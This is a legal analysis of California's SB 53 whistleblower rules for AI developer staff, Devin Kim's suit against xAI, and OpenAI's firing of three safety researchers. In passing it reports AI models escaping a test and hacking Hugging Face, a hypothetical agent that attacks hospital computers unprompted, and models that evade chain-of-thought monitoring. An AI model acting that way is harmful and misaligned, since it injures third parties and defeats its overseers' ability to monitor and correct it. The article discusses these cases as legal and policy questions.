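Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can either post a notice at the workplace, give the same notice to new staff and periodically send it to remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it. A company that chooses the annual notice has to decide who its covered employees are. Its list of recipients could later help an employee on the list show that they were covered, but could make this harder for an employee who was left off.

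A large frontier developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, it must update the person who made a report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report, so directors learn of serious safety complaints even if the managers responsible object.

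The channel has weaknesses. LawAI notes that the law does not stop a company from trying to work out who made a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. The law also does not define "reasonable". A company could have its own lawyers handle the reports, whose duty is to the company, not the employee.

A covered employee may use the anonymous reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The ban on retaliation protects the employee only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. For example, a researcher who sincerely misreads a test result and submits an anonymous report has used the channel properly. But if the company discovers who wrote the report and dismisses the researcher, a court could find that the belief was honest but not reasonable, and the researcher would have no claim under section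 1107.1.

### What an employee can recover

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. National Law Review contrasts this with the rest of SB 53, which private individuals cannot enforce. If a developer ignores its safety framework and dismisses an employee for reporting it, the employee can sue over the dismissal but not over the failure to follow the framework.

The statute's most useful remedy may be an early injunction. A judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the section, and must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order could, for example, return an employee to work while the case continues, which could also keep their equity vesting. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated reasons.

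The court may award legal fees to an employee who wins, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer as it does under section 1102.5.

Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower who sues can recover damages. LawAI expects that they could. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees. Luskin notes that the section does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and predicts litigation over what is available. "Limited" goes further than the statute's text, which says that the section's remedies add to those under all other state laws. A dismissed employee could therefore also bring the public-policy tort claim that Gordon Tameny used against Arco, and argue that section 1107.1 is the statute that supports it. If the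 court agreed, it could award punitive damages.

LawAI gives $10,000 per violation as the maximum penalty for retaliation. That figure comes from section 1102.5, which awards the money to the employee and applies the penalty to violations "of this section". The penalty clearly applies when a company punishes someone for reporting a breach of SB 53. It is less clear that it applies when a company punishes a covered employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because only section 1107.1 protects those reports. The California Department of Industrial Relations did not include section 1107.1 in its June 2026 list of the retaliation laws the Labor Commissioner enforces.

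SB 53's larger penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. It does not cover retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that only the attorney general can seek it. A company that dismisses an employee for revealing an incident could owe $10,000 plus whatever a court awards, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report the incident.

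### One danger, three people

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release an AI agent. In internal tests, the agent sometimes attacks hospital computer systems without being told to. The tests suggest that one such attack after release would seriously injure 40 patients. The developer has followed its safety framework, published an accurate account of the tests and complied with all other laws.

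Three people separately call the attorney general's hotline: a contractor the developer hired to red-team the agent, an engineer employed to build the product's interface, and a safety researcher employed to assess this kind of risk. The developer finds out, ends the contract and dismisses both employees. The table shows who has a claim under sections 1102.5 and 1107.1, first on these facts, then if the tests had pointed to 60 injuries, and finally if the developer had also skipped a test that its framework promised.

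| | 40 people, no law broken | 60 people, no law broken | 40 or 60 people, promised test skipped and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Product engineer | No claim | No claim | Claim under 1102.5 |
| Safety researcher | No claim | Claim under 1107.1 | Claim under both |

At 40 injuries, the researcher is unprotected only because a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people. The danger is of a kind the law lists, and the researcher is a covered employee. At 60 injuries, the researcher is protected, but the engineer, who knows the same facts, is not. The engineer's best argument would be that the job included some responsibility for security, which might make the engineer a covered employee. The contractor could argue that the work was long-term and full-time enough to amount to employment, an argument LawAI thinks possible.

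In real cases, nobody can predict injuries so precisely. The statute covers a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties, even if the most likely number is lower. A researcher who expects 40 injuries but sees a real chance of 80 could have a claim. SB 53 does not specify how large the chance must be.

If the 60 patients were hurt in separate attacks over several months, they might not count as victims of a single incident. If a criminal had directed the agent to attack the hospitals, LawAI reads the definition as excluding the danger, however many people it threatened.

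The skipped test changes the result because it gives both employees a violation of law to report, so the number of people in danger no longer matters. An employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would do well to check first whether the developer has also strayed from its framework or misdescribed its tests.

New York's general whistleblower law would probably protect all three people even at 40 injuries. It extends to contractors and, according to LawAI, covers significant harm to a single person.

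### How contractors lost their protection

The contractor in the example would have had more protection under an earlier version of SB 53. In July 2025, the bill protected employees and contractors of large developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September, about a week before the committee's last hearing. The new text removed protection for contractors and limited protection for catastrophic-risk reports to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents.

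The committee wrote in its analysis of 11 September that outside red-teamers and auditors would therefore have no protection. The same late changes also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

It is not publicly known who asked for the contractors' removal. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* quotes Wiener's communications director as saying the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not remember many of the details, and his staff declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from dozens of organisations but no direct communications with his office.

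### The argument over a narrow law

Critics object most strongly to the threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk would cause. LawAI calls a threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented, and worries that people will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a risk meets it. Laws for the aviation, car and rail industries protect employees and contractors without requiring them to predict a disaster of a particular size.

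In June 2025, the governor's expert group suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of whistleblower reports, perhaps on a "good faith" standard. It noted that releasing a model without following the company's safety policy might be dangerous but legal. SB 53 partly follows this advice by making it illegal for a large developer not to follow its published framework, but it applies the "good faith" standard only to access to the internal reporting channel.

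Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against companies, and that Encode took the companies' wish to protect trade secrets seriously. LawAI sees another advantage in limiting the protections to safety staff, because they are likely to know most about the risks and therefore to make better-informed reports.

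The trade-secret argument for excluding contractors is weak. The law protects only reports to superiors, certain colleagues and government, not disclosures to the press or competitors, so a contractor who called the attorney general in confidence would put few secrets at risk. The argument from expertise is also weak, since a professional red-teamer may understand a model's dangers better than many of the developer's employees.

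Business groups opposed any special rule for AI. In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that existing law already protected employees who report illegal conduct, and that tying protection to illegality gives everyone a clear standard. This objection still applies to the 50-person threshold, because two competent researchers could easily disagree about whether a failure would injure 40 people or 60. A lower threshold would at least make fewer cases depend on that estimate. The groups' claim that existing law was enough is less persuasive, since section 1102.5 does not cover lawful dangers and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they also cited, is mainly about fraud.

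Luskin argues that employees might do better to ignore SB 53 and sue under the public-policy tort, which has no casualty threshold. That would help someone who reported a violation, but it would do little for someone who reported a danger to 40 people that broke no law, because California's courts require a link to a statute or regulation.

### Which developers it covers, and what has happened since

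California does not have to publish a list of frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI from public information, and considered only OpenAI large. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and is now almost certainly large, because an affiliate's revenue counts. Anthropic had already described itself as a frontier developer in its letter supporting the bill, and its revenue is far above $500 million. Google very probably qualifies too, although outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power a company has used.

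SB 53 protects only people whose employment falls under California law, so it would not help Google DeepMind's engineers in London. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

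As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known penalties for retaliation under section 1107.1 and no publicly known judgments interpreting it. This is weak evidence about how often employees have used the law, because their reports are confidential. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports every year, starting in 2027. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI may give a court an early chance to apply California's whistleblower law to a frontier developer.

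In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and reported that Wiener called this a mistake. Under the statute, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. To be protected, an ordinary engineer who told the state about a similar escape would need to point to some other violation, perhaps of computer crime law. A covered employee could argue that a model that had escaped and hacked another company might go on to cause $1 billion of damage, but would have to persuade a court that this fear was reasonable. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to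 strengthen it.

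## Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the chatbot Grok, sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026. Kim says xAI dismissed him in September 2025 because he kept warning that Grok was biased and could help people make weapons. SB 53's protections for safety staff took effect more than three months after the dismissal, so he has to rely mainly on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, and on the public-policy tort.

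### What Kim alleges

Almost everything publicly known about Kim's dismissal comes from his side, mainly from the complaint his lawyers filed, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). No court has yet tested its claims.

According to the complaint, Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built software that staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of its co-founders. Kim says he then complained repeatedly:

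- In December 2024, after xAI released an image generator, he told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety work had too few resources.
- In January 2025 he warned Hendrycks that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He also raised this with Ba.
- In July 2025 he repeated the warning to the leader of a research team, and proposed stricter tests of biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.
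- In August 2025 he sent the legal department a written report on Grok's discrimination between racial groups. Ba received a copy.

Ba allegedly responded to such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless", and had said in 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway". According to the complaint, Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba ignored his instructions.

On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim updated Musk on the bias project, which he planned to present to xAI's leadership the following week. On Monday evening, Ba told Kim the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. Hendrycks later told Kim he had argued with Ba again, and that Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal. Kim messaged Musk that night to ask for his job back, but Musk did not reply.

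Hendrycks could be Kim's most important witness, but he is not neutral. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026), a republished Reuters report.

The complaint also argues that events proved Kim right. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". After Kim left, people used Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) says this caused a global uproar. However, the images are weak evidence about the dismissal, because the complaint does not allege that Kim had warned about such images specifically.

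### Why SpaceX is a defendant

SpaceX did not own xAI when Ba, who is not a defendant, fired Kim. Musk announced the acquisition on 2 February 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). Kim's lawyers say SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities along with its assets. SpaceX could dispute this, because a parent company is not automatically liable for a subsidiary's wrongs. Having SpaceX as a defendant could also affect the size of any award, since the complaint asks for punitive damages in proportion to the defendants' ability to pay.

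Neither company immediately responded when Reuters asked about the lawsuit, and no detailed public reply was known by early December 2026. Kim testified to the New York City Council on 16 October. At the hearing, a SpaceX government relations manager said she did not know about the dismissal, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed the manager was lying. The manager's answer gives little indication of how the companies will defend the case.

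### The five claims

| Claim | What Kim must prove |
|---|---|
| Retaliation under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code | He gave a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, information that he reasonably believed disclosed a violation of law, and this contributed to his dismissal. It is also enough if xAI dismissed him because it expected him to make such a report. |
| Retaliation under section 98.6 of the Labor Code | xAI dismissed him for conduct that the Labor Code protects, including reports under section 1102.5. |
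| Wrongful termination in violation of public policy | Conduct protected by a fundamental public policy, rooted in a statute or similar law, was a substantial reason for his dismissal. |
| Unfair competition | xAI engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice that cost him money or property. |
| Breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing | xAI unfairly deprived him of a benefit due under his contract, in this case equity. |

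If Kim did not report a violation of law, the first two claims fail, and the third and fourth lose most of their support. If he did, the second claim may be useful because, since 2024, section 98.6 has presumed retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of protected conduct, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Kim's August report and September update both fall within that period.

According to Kang, Kim also told the New York council that xAI had pressured him to bypass safety features. But his complaint invokes only the part of section 1102.5 that covers reports, not refusals.

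### Tying a safety warning to a law

The complaint does not cite SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed two weeks after Kim's dismissal. California courts do not normally apply a new statute to earlier conduct, and the same limit applies to the public-policy tort.

The act would have given Kim only partial protection even if it had been in force. He says he joined the safety team full time in July 2025 and helped collect data on catastrophic risks, so he would probably have been a covered employee. His warnings about biological weapons might have been protected even if xAI had broken no law, provided they were specific enough. His report on racial bias would not have counted as a report of catastrophic risk, although he was discussing the bias project with Musk three days before Ba fired him.

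Section 1102.5 does not separately protect reports of threats to public health or safety, although *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a page by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, states that it does. Such protection would make Kim's case much easier. Without it, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight tries to connect his warnings to several existing laws.

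For the weapons warnings, the complaint cites a federal criminal statute, section 842(p) of title 18. The relevant part forbids giving someone information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. The complaint alleges that xAI would be giving such information to users when it "knew or had reason to know" that they intended violence, but under the statute having reason to know is not enough. A company will rarely know what a stranger plans to do with its chatbot's answer, and Kim's warnings were mostly about what Grok might do in the future.

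For the bias report, the lawyers rely on section 11549.63 of California's Government Code, which declares that "no individual or group should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI and calls for guardrails against dangers including bioterrorism. The quoted passage closely fits Kim's concerns, but it states a principle and does not tell private developers what they must do, so xAI can argue that nobody can report a violation of it. The passage may be more useful for the tort, which protects public policies, but the California Supreme Court in *Green* still described the protected reports as reports of statutory violations.

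The consumer-protection argument looks stronger. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids businesses to misrepresent the characteristics of what they sell, and the state's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Both laws apply to private companies, and neither requires a catastrophe. Kim says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. But the complaint does not identify which statements misled customers, or allege that Kim told his superiors that xAI's marketing was false. He will probably have to show that his findings, compared with xAI's public statements, gave him reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

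Kim does not have to prove that he named any of these laws when he complained. xAI also cannot defeat the claim just by showing that it already knew about Grok's faults, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the employer already knows about the violation.

The complaint also directly alleges lawbreaking, saying that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that European Union law required, until Musk intervened. The complaint does not say that Kim reported this. Section 1102.5 might not have protected him if he had, because it covers violations of federal, state and local law.

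### Who has to prove the motive

Managers rarely write down that they are firing someone for whistleblowing, so retaliation cases often depend on which side has to prove the motive. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code has set that rule for claims under section 1102.5 since 2003. Some courts still used a federal test under which the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext.

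The California Supreme Court settled which test applies in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). Wallen Lawson handled PPG's paint sales at several Lowe's home-improvement stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from Lowe's. Lawson reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, saying he had missed his sales goals. A federal judge used the federal test and ruled for PPG without a trial, because Lawson had not shown that this explanation was a pretext. The appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court which test applied.

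Justice Leondra Kruger, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, explained that section 1102.6 has two steps:

1. The employee must show that retaliation was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that this is more likely than not.
2. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway "for legitimate, independent reasons". In California, this standard means that the claim is highly probable.

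Proskauer's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc., 12 Cal. 5th 703 (2022)* (2022) explains that an employee can meet the first step even if the employer also had good reasons for the dismissal. The law firm expects the second step to make it harder for employers to win at trial or to have a judge end the case before then.

Kim's best evidence on the first step is the timing, Ba's alleged remarks about safety and the changing explanations. xAI could respond that he had complained for nine months without losing his job, and that a company trying to silence him would probably not have let him move to the safety team full time in July. Kim could answer that Musk and others supported the work while Ba, who made the decision, opposed it.

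On the second step, xAI would have to show that it would have dismissed Kim that September even if he had reported nothing. Showing that it could lawfully have dismissed an at-will employee would not be enough. Earlier poor performance reviews, or an existing plan to close the project, would help its case. Ba's alleged statement that the project was "not working out" is awkward for xAI, because that project produced the findings Kim reported. A jury would have to decide whether Ba objected to the quality of the work or to its conclusions.

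The section 1102.6 test makes it easier for Kim to prove why xAI fired him, but he must still prove that section 1102.5 protected his reports. The test does not apply to the public-policy tort, for which he must show that the protected conduct was a substantial reason for the dismissal, not merely a contributing one.

### Lost equity and other damages

Kim seeks lost pay and benefits, compensation for emotional distress, punitive damages and legal fees. The complaint gives no total and does not specify how much equity he lost or when it would have vested. Kim does not specifically ask the court to reinstate him.

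Kim could recover the value of his unvested equity in two ways. Under the retaliation and wrongful termination claims, it would be part of the compensation he lost because of xAI's unlawful act. He would need to show that he would probably have stayed long enough for the equity to vest, but not that xAI fired him to keep the equity. Under the good-faith claim, he alleges that xAI fired him partly to prevent vesting.

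The good-faith claim is hard for an at-will employee to win. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the covenant of good faith cannot turn at-will employment into a guarantee of continued employment. The court said an employer might still breach the covenant by dismissing someone to cheat them out of a benefit they were clearly entitled to, such as pay already earned. It is harder to show a clear entitlement to unvested equity than to the vested units that OpenAI threatened to cancel.

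If Kim wins, the parties may also disagree about the value of the equity. xAI was a private company when it dismissed him, but its parent's shares have traded publicly since June 2026. The court would have to decide what equity he would have held and which date's price to use. It would normally subtract what he has earned since, or could reasonably have earned, in comparable work.

Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the wrongful act, so Ba's seniority could help Kim even though the complaint presents Ba as defying Musk. Kim also requests punitive damages under the Unfair Competition Law, which generally allows private plaintiffs only injunctions and restitution.

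### Arbitration and the state of the case

As of early December 2026, no ruling, settlement or request to move the case to arbitration was publicly known. Kim has asked for a jury trial. It is not public whether he signed an arbitration agreement, but OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that another former xAI employee, who worked in finance, had made an arbitration demand describing unlawful activity at the company. If Kim signed an arbitration agreement and xAI invokes it, a private arbitrator would probably decide most of his claims.

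Eight former SpaceX employees avoided arbitration on grounds that would not help Kim. They say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. In November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that they could stay in court (Law360, *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*; Holland, 2026, *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses*). Federal law lets people with sexual harassment disputes refuse arbitration even if they agreed to it in advance, but Kim does not allege harassment.

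## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, and the researchers say they were doing their jobs. Devin Kim complained inside xAI, so his main difficulty is tying what he said to a law. The OpenAI researchers would also have to do that, and they have a second difficulty because much of the dispute is about what they told people outside the company.

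### The dismissals

All three worked on ways to monitor advanced models. One way is to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of problems. Researchers call a model monitorable if such checks work.

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its findings in late August. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal,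 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Later that month, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds, again citing the Journal, that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

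| | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitorability; contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
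| Balesni | Tests of models' alignment; commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their answers mainly in an open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three of the company's oversight bodies. They deny that they were The Information's source, and say the article damaged their own work. They also mention a rumour about the sharing of a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. EconoTimes reported that by 23 October OpenAI had said it was finalising contracts with outside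 safety assessors.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their dismissal was not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when asked which policies the researchers had broken.

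The public still does not know what information left the company, who received it, which of the three used disappearing messages, or which rule each of them broke. The researchers may be able to find out more, since section 1198.5 of California's Labor Code lets former employees inspect their personnel files. No lawsuit, official inquiry or settlement was publicly known by late October 2026. That means little so soon after a dismissal, because a former employee generally has two years to bring the public-policy tort claim and three to sue under section 1102.5.

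### The best case for each side

OpenAI could be in the right even if every statement in the letter is true. Permission to discuss an investigation with METR does not cover discussing model designs with Greenblatt. The letter came out two weeks before the Journal's report on the chats and mentions neither Greenblatt nor Signal. An employer also cannot establish what it has lost when messages delete themselves. OpenAI had recent cause to worry about security, because police had arrested one of its engineers a few weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. If the company had wanted to punish people for urging restraint, it could have punished many others. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that popularised a term Wang had coined.

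The researchers' best argument is that OpenAI was making up the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, although it calls its policies clear. If so, it may have dismissed Korbak for breaking a rule that did not exist when he acted. Wang's case is the oddest of the three. She says she made one mistake, reported it herself, and had already asked for the access to be removed. Many employers would have just fixed the account. All three had also posted publicly in September, either calling for AI companies to slow down or raising safety concerns. A jury might doubt that three allies in the same cause each committed a different sackable offence by the same week.

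In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI can cite his case as evidence that it has long enforced its confidentiality rules, and the researchers dismissed in 2026 can cite it as evidence that the company uses those rules against critics.

### Whether they made protected disclosures

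Korbak and Balesni were very probably covered employees under SB 53. Both worked on detecting when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and such deception is one kind of critical safety incident. Wang was probably covered too. Her title of program manager makes this arguable, but she co-led the work of showing that models are safe, which at least helps to manage the risk.

SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not protect everything a covered employee says. METR, Greenblatt and the public are not permitted recipients under either law, so disclosures to them, including the September posts, are not protected. Both laws do protect reports to superiors. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives. Korbak investigated why Astra-class models had become less monitorable, and presumably told someone in charge what he found.

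Whether SB 53 protects those conversations depends mainly on their content. Suppose Korbak told his manager that a particular model could now evade OpenAI's monitoring, and that he expected it to carry out a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage if the company released it. SB 53 would protect that report if his belief was reasonable. It would probably not protect a general argument, such as the one in the letter, that the industry should avoid designs that are hard to monitor, even if that argument is correct. In what they have published, the three do not describe giving a specific warning of catastrophe or say that they reported a violation of law.

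The researchers may have made such reports without saying so publicly, since describing them might reveal confidential information. But they have not publicly identified a protected disclosure, and without one neither whistleblower statute applies, regardless of OpenAI's motive.

The suspicion that the researchers were The Information's source does not help them, because section 1102.5 covers suspected reports to the government or a superior but not suspected leaks to a journalist.

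### Staff whose job is to talk to evaluators

No California statute directly protects an employee for speaking to an outside evaluator, even when the employer assigned them to do so. Embedding evaluators inside a developer doesn't solve this, because both statutes protect internal reports only when they go to certain colleagues with power to investigate, and an evaluator isn't an employee even with an employee's level of access.

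If OpenAI authorised Korbak to give METR certain information, he did not breach his confidentiality agreement by doing so, and the company would have trouble suing him for damages. But OpenAI has not sued him, and that permission would not protect him from dismissal, because an employer can dismiss an at-will employee even for following instructions.

Employees have more legal protection when the evaluator's work is connected to one of the developer's legal duties. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and forbids them to make materially false statements about that risk. If a manager told an employee to give METR doctored test results so that the company could publish a falsely reassuring report, section 1102.5 would protect the employee's refusal. An employee who volunteered the true results to METR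 would have a weaker argument. They could claim under the public-policy tort that they had helped the company meet a statutory duty, but the duty belongs to the company, and no court has extended the tort that far for an AI evaluator.

A cautious employee could report any serious concern to a superior before raising it with the evaluator. The report might then be a protected disclosure, but the message to the evaluator still would not be, so the company could say that it dismissed the employee for that message rather than the report.

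A written procedure like the one the letter requests would make it harder for OpenAI to decide after the fact that an employee's conduct was a breach. It would give employees job security only if it included a promise not to dismiss those who followed it, and if a court treated that promise as part of the employment contract.

### Confidentiality as a defence

An at-will employer does not have to justify a dismissal until the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to it. Under the test from *Lawson*, the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for independent reasons. Whether a breach of confidentiality is an independent reason depends on how closely the breach is tied to the protected report.

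If an employee sends the attorney general a confidential document showing that the company has broken its safety framework, the same act both breaches confidentiality and reports the violation. The company therefore cannot rely on the breach to justify dismissal, although section 1102.5 leaves room for employers to protect trade secrets. If the employee instead gives the document to a manager and also sends it to an outside researcher on Signal, only the report to the manager is protected. The company could win in that case, but it would have to show that it would also have dismissed someone for sending out an equally sensitive document that embarrassed nobody.

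On that question, a court would want to know whether OpenAI had banned Signal in writing before September, how many other employees used it with outsiders, and what happened to them. If executives also used it for sensitive business and kept their jobs, OpenAI's defence would be weaker. Wang's lawyers would ask whether OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone else for opening an email by mistake.

OpenAI would not have to prove that the researchers leaked anything. A dismissal based on an honest mistake is not retaliation, so proof that somebody else was The Information's source would help the researchers only if it showed that OpenAI never believed the accusation.

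The letter's complaint that nobody asked the researchers about the board memo has limited legal weight. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), an executive dismissed over sexual harassment complaints said his employer had promised not to dismiss him without good cause. The California Supreme Court held that an employer who has made such a promise must investigate appropriately, tell the employee about the allegations and give them a chance to respond. Employees without such a promise do not have these rights, though a hurried, one-sided investigation may still help persuade a jury that the employer's stated reason was false.

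An employer can also rely on misconduct it discovers after dismissing someone. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), Christine McKennon sued a newspaper publisher for age discrimination, then admitted under questioning that she had copied confidential financial papers before losing her job. The US Supreme Court held that the copying did not defeat her claim but would normally rule out reinstatement and end her back pay on the date the employer discovered it. California's courts take a similar approach. If the researchers sued, OpenAI's lawyers would therefore search their messages for further breaches.

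Section 980 of the Labor Code may also have limited OpenAI's request to see the phones. It generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text and instant messages, but it makes an exception for content that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception for the chats with Greenblatt. A search through everything else on an unlocked phone would be harder to justify, and OpenAI's search may or may not have gone that far, since its extent isn't public.

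### Acting together under federal labour law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Unlike under the whistleblower laws, they need not report a violation, and they may take their grievance to customers, legislators or the press. If an employer dismisses them for it, the National Labor Relations Board can order reinstatement and back pay, but not punitive damages. An employee must file a charge within six months, so the OpenAI researchers have until about the end of March 2027.

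The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, reward or responsibly direct other employees, or who can effectively recommend such decisions. A job title does not determine whether someone is a supervisor, and the employer must prove that the exclusion applies. Wang would be a supervisor if she had that kind of authority over the people in her programme, but not if she only coordinated their work.

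The US Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, those who make and carry out company policy, from the protection of the National Labor Relations Act. Korbak co-authored OpenAI's safety strategy, and Balesni was working on commitments between rival companies, so OpenAI could argue that both were managers. That argument would be harder to make about Balesni if OpenAI also claimed that he had no authority to share what he shared.

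Even for employees the act covers, it is doubtful that a protest about product safety counts as mutual aid or protection. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may campaign on matters beyond their own workplace, including minimum-wage legislation, but that the act stops protecting them when the link to their interests as employees becomes too weak. In 1953, the Court had ruled that a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, could dismiss technicians for disloyalty. During a dispute over their contract, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute.

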